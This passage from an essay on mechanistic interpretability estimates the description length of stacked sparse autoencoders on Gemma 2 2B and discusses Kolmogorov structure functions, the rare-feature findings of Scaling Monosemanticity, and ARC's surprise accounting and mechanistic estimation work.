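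Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity. People must be able to understand each latent separately, and the explanation of several latents together must be the sum of their separate explanations. A stack has the right additive form because it sums its stages' outputs. But a later latent that people can understand only alongside an earlier one, as on the time-of-day circle, would fail the requirement. A stack of eight SAEs with 16,384 latents each has about 8.6 billion pairs of latents that could interact in this way.

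### An illustration with eight stages

As a hypothetical example, suppose we explain Gemma 2 2B with a stack of eight SAEs that each use 50 of their 16,384 latents per token. Naming a latent takes 14 bits and recording its strength takes 8, so each stage takes 1,100 bits per token and all eight take 8,800. The activation has 2,304 entries, which take 18,432 bits at 8 bits each. The stack's description is a little under half as long as the activation, but with 17 stages it would be longer.

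This comparison ignores the residual. If the message must also include the residual, to some fixed precision, then each stage has to save more bits on the residual than it costs. Suppose a stage removes a share $\delta$ of the variance in every direction, and the residual is still much larger than the required precision. By the Gaussian formula from rate-distortion theory, the stage saves

$$\frac{2304}{2}\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-\delta}\ \text{bits per token}.$$

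If $\delta$ is a third, the average for the later boosted SAEs on Gemma, the stage saves about 670 bits but adds 1,100, so the total description gets longer. The stage would have to remove 48% of the variance to save as many bits as it adds. A more efficient code for the set of active latents would reduce the added bits to about 890, but the stage would still need to remove about 41%. The real SAEs may have used a different number of latents, and their residuals don't shrink equally in every direction, so the later stages may still have shortened the description. But the estimate suggests that a stage can reduce the error substantially and still make the explanation longer.

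The dictionaries are a bigger problem. Eight SAEs at each of Gemma's 26 layers hold about 15.7 billion parameters, counting encoders and decoders. Gemma itself has 2.6 billion, or 2.0 billion without the table that turns tokens into vectors. The receiver in a two-part code needs only the decoders, but these still hold 7.9 billion parameters, three to four times as many as the model.

Someone who only wanted to compress activations might not mind the size of the dictionaries, because they only have to be stored once. At a single layer, the eight decoders take up about 2.4 billion bits at 8 bits per number. Not counting the residual, the stack saves about 9,600 bits per token, so it makes up for the size of the decoders after 250,000 tokens. But someone who wants to understand the model also has to read the descriptions of 3.4 million latents. At 20 words each, that is 68 million words, or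 about 4,500 hours of reading.

A shared dictionary would shrink the stack considerably. If all eight stages at a layer used the same 16,384 directions, as the steps of a matching pursuit SAE do, the whole stack would hold about one billion numbers, less than half as many as the model. A person would have about 426,000 descriptions to read. Each token would still take 8,800 bits to describe, since the description would still have to identify each active latent and give its strength.

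Sparser directions would shorten the dictionary further. A direction with only 100 nonzero entries takes about 1,900 bits to write down, including their positions, compared with 18,432 for a full one. But the SAE would probably need more active latents, at 22 bits each, to reach the same error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also suggest arranging latents in a tree, so that the message includes "bird" only if "animal" is active. This always saves bits, but very few when the features are rare. If "animal" applies to 10% of tokens and "bird" to 2%, recording which are present takes 0.541 bits per token with the tree and 0.544 with separate latents for birds and other animals.

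### How the remainder can shrink

It would be convenient if some general law guaranteed that longer explanations leave steadily less unexplained. In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a function that describes this trade-off for a single piece of data. Let $x$ be a string of bits, and let $K(x)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, be the length of the shortest program that prints it. A model of $x$ is a finite set $S$ of strings that includes $x$, and $K(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that lists the set. Anyone who knows $S$ needs about $\log_2|S|$ more bits to pick out $x$. Kolmogorov's structure function is

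$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2|S| \;:\; x\in S,\; K(S)\le\alpha\},$$

the smallest remainder that a model of at most $\alpha$ bits can leave.

For example, let $x$ be 500 random bits followed by a copy of those bits. With almost no model, the remainder is 1,000 bits. Adding a few bits to the model to state that the second half repeats the first reduces the remainder to 500. After that, each extra bit of model removes only one bit of remainder, because the model is copying out the random bits, so the total length stays the same and the longer models explain nothing more.

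*Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (Vereshchagin and Vitányi, 2004) proves that this curve can take almost any shape. The total, $\alpha + h_x(\alpha)$, can't rise by more than a small amount as $\alpha$ grows, since an extra bit in the model can always record one more bit of the data. For any curve that meets this condition and has suitable endpoints, some string has a structure function that follows it closely. A very short model may capture all the structure in one string, while for another the total may stay flat as the model grows by hundreds of bits, then fall sharply when the model becomes slightly longer.

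So no general law guarantees that the next stage of a stack will help as much as the last, or that a plateau will continue. But the theorem proves only that strings with these curves exist, and a trained network's activations may behave much better. The theorem also allows any computable set as a model, a far more general class than sums of fixed directions. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe their results as "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world" and offer them as a guide for studying narrower kinds of model.

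They also show that a computer can approximate the curve only from above. A longer search may find a better explanation, but no general method can confirm that the best one has been found.

For a neural network, we know where the curve must reach zero, because the weights and the text together leave no remainder. Gemma's weights take about 42 billion bits at 16 bits each, and the text adds at most 18 bits per token. The decoders of the illustrative stack take about 63 billion bits even at 8 bits per number. For a few million tokens of text, the stack is therefore longer than the weights and the text combined.

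### The price of rare features

Rare features make it especially hard to keep a dictionary short. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE lacked latents for many London boroughs. To see which concepts got their own latents, the team chose 100 to 200 chemical elements, and similar numbers of cities, animals and foods, and measured how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data.

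An SAE became more likely than not to have a latent for a concept when the concept's frequency reached slightly below 1/N, where N is the SAE's number of live latents (those that activate at least once on a large sample of text). The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents. By this rule, an SAE would need roughly a billion live latents to be likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A stack with 16,384 latents per stage would need about 61,000 stages, even if no latent duplicated another.

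If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the amount of training text would also have to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

A description-length calculation gives another reason to leave rare features out. Writing down a new direction with 2,304 entries takes 18,432 bits. If the new latent saves 20 bits each time its concept appears, the concept has to appear about 920 times before the savings offset those bits. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, this takes 920 billion tokens of text. With less text, the shortest description omits the latent, even if the model represents the concept.

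An SAE can still express a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York state, which together could identify New York City. Combining latents lengthens a token's description but requires no new direction. A count of missing latents therefore overstates how much information is missing.

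Templeton and colleagues judged in 2024 that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, though they had no estimate of how many there were. They expected that finding them all, across every layer, would take much more compute than training the model itself, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient methods.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, also scores explanations in bits. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines the total surprise of an explanation as the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once we have it. The first part counts the details that the explanation had to specify or that "just worked out", and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance.

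ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin flip, this would be 256 bits of surprise. Better explanations bring the total down:

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still surprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
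| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation accounts for everything. One half of the circuit computes the negation of the other, so one half is always TRUE, which makes the final OR always TRUE.

The third row shows how someone building an explanation in stages could stop too early. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves barely more than 15, so a rule that stops when a stage brings no real gain would have stopped there. It would have missed the next stage, which depends on this one and saves another 84 bits.

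Unlike ordinary MDL, surprise accounting also requires an explanation of why the circuit produces its outputs. Applied to the circuit's 256 outputs, MDL would select the rule "always TRUE", which fits perfectly but doesn't explain why the circuit obeys it. A stack of SAEs has the same limitation, because it describes the activations without explaining how the weights produce them. ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation, but only if nothing else has a lower total surprise.

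ARC's *AlgZoo* applies this standard to small trained networks. ARC considers a network fully understood if the explanation's total surprise is at most the number of bits of optimisation used to select the weights. That number can't exceed the size of the weights, so a full explanation can't be longer than the network.

The smallest example has ten parameters and picks out the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. ARC's explanation divides the inputs into regions and checks the network's behaviour in each, which takes about 40 bits in total. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation. The same approach fails for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation soon becomes longer than the weights.

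ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. The larger network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons compute, but most of the others have too many connections to analyse in the same way. The approximation errors also grow as the neurons become more complex. Full understanding in this sense is therefore still out of reach even for networks millions of times smaller than Gemma 2 2B.

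### Explanations that only machines read

A long explanation may be acceptable if a machine can use it. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the explanation can be as large as the network, up to a constant factor, and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm uses it to estimate how often the network would do something, such as cause a catastrophe. By this standard, a stack with six to eight times as many parameters as Gemma wouldn't be too long.

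Such an explanation could make it much easier to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. We would have to run the network on about $10^{18}$ random inputs to see one catastrophe. An algorithm given the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply the results.

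ARC's test is whether the algorithm's estimates are at least as accurate as those from random sampling with the same amount of computation. An explanation could pass by containing the answer, so ARC requires good average accuracy over many randomly chosen questions. These requirements replace the requirement that an explanation be short, and ARC gives up human understanding as a goal.

The main result so far, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), estimates the average output of a network with random weights from those weights, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. But random networks have learned nothing, and ARC expects that for trained networks the algorithm will need advice about their structure. This advice might be a compressed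 description of the weights, although ARC doubts that this idea works exactly as stated. If it did, even explanations written for machines would depend on finding a short description of the weights.

A key question is whether anyone can find these explanations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director describes the organisation as betting that explaining what a network does isn't much harder than finding the network by training. The director puts the odds that this is true below 50-50, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

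Another question is whether a machine can check the explanation it finds. In ARC's approach, one algorithm builds the explanation alongside the network's training, and another can use it without verifying it. Verification could multiply the running time by the number of parameters, which for Gemma is over two billion, and ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible.

A stack of SAEs is easier to check, at least in part. Anyone can measure its error on new text, and a language model can test the descriptions of its latents one at a time. A machine could then search all 3.4 million descriptions for latents related to, say, deception, and researchers would need to read only the matches. Even a very long stack would then be useful for investigating a particular suspicion, although the search would miss any latent with an inaccurate description.
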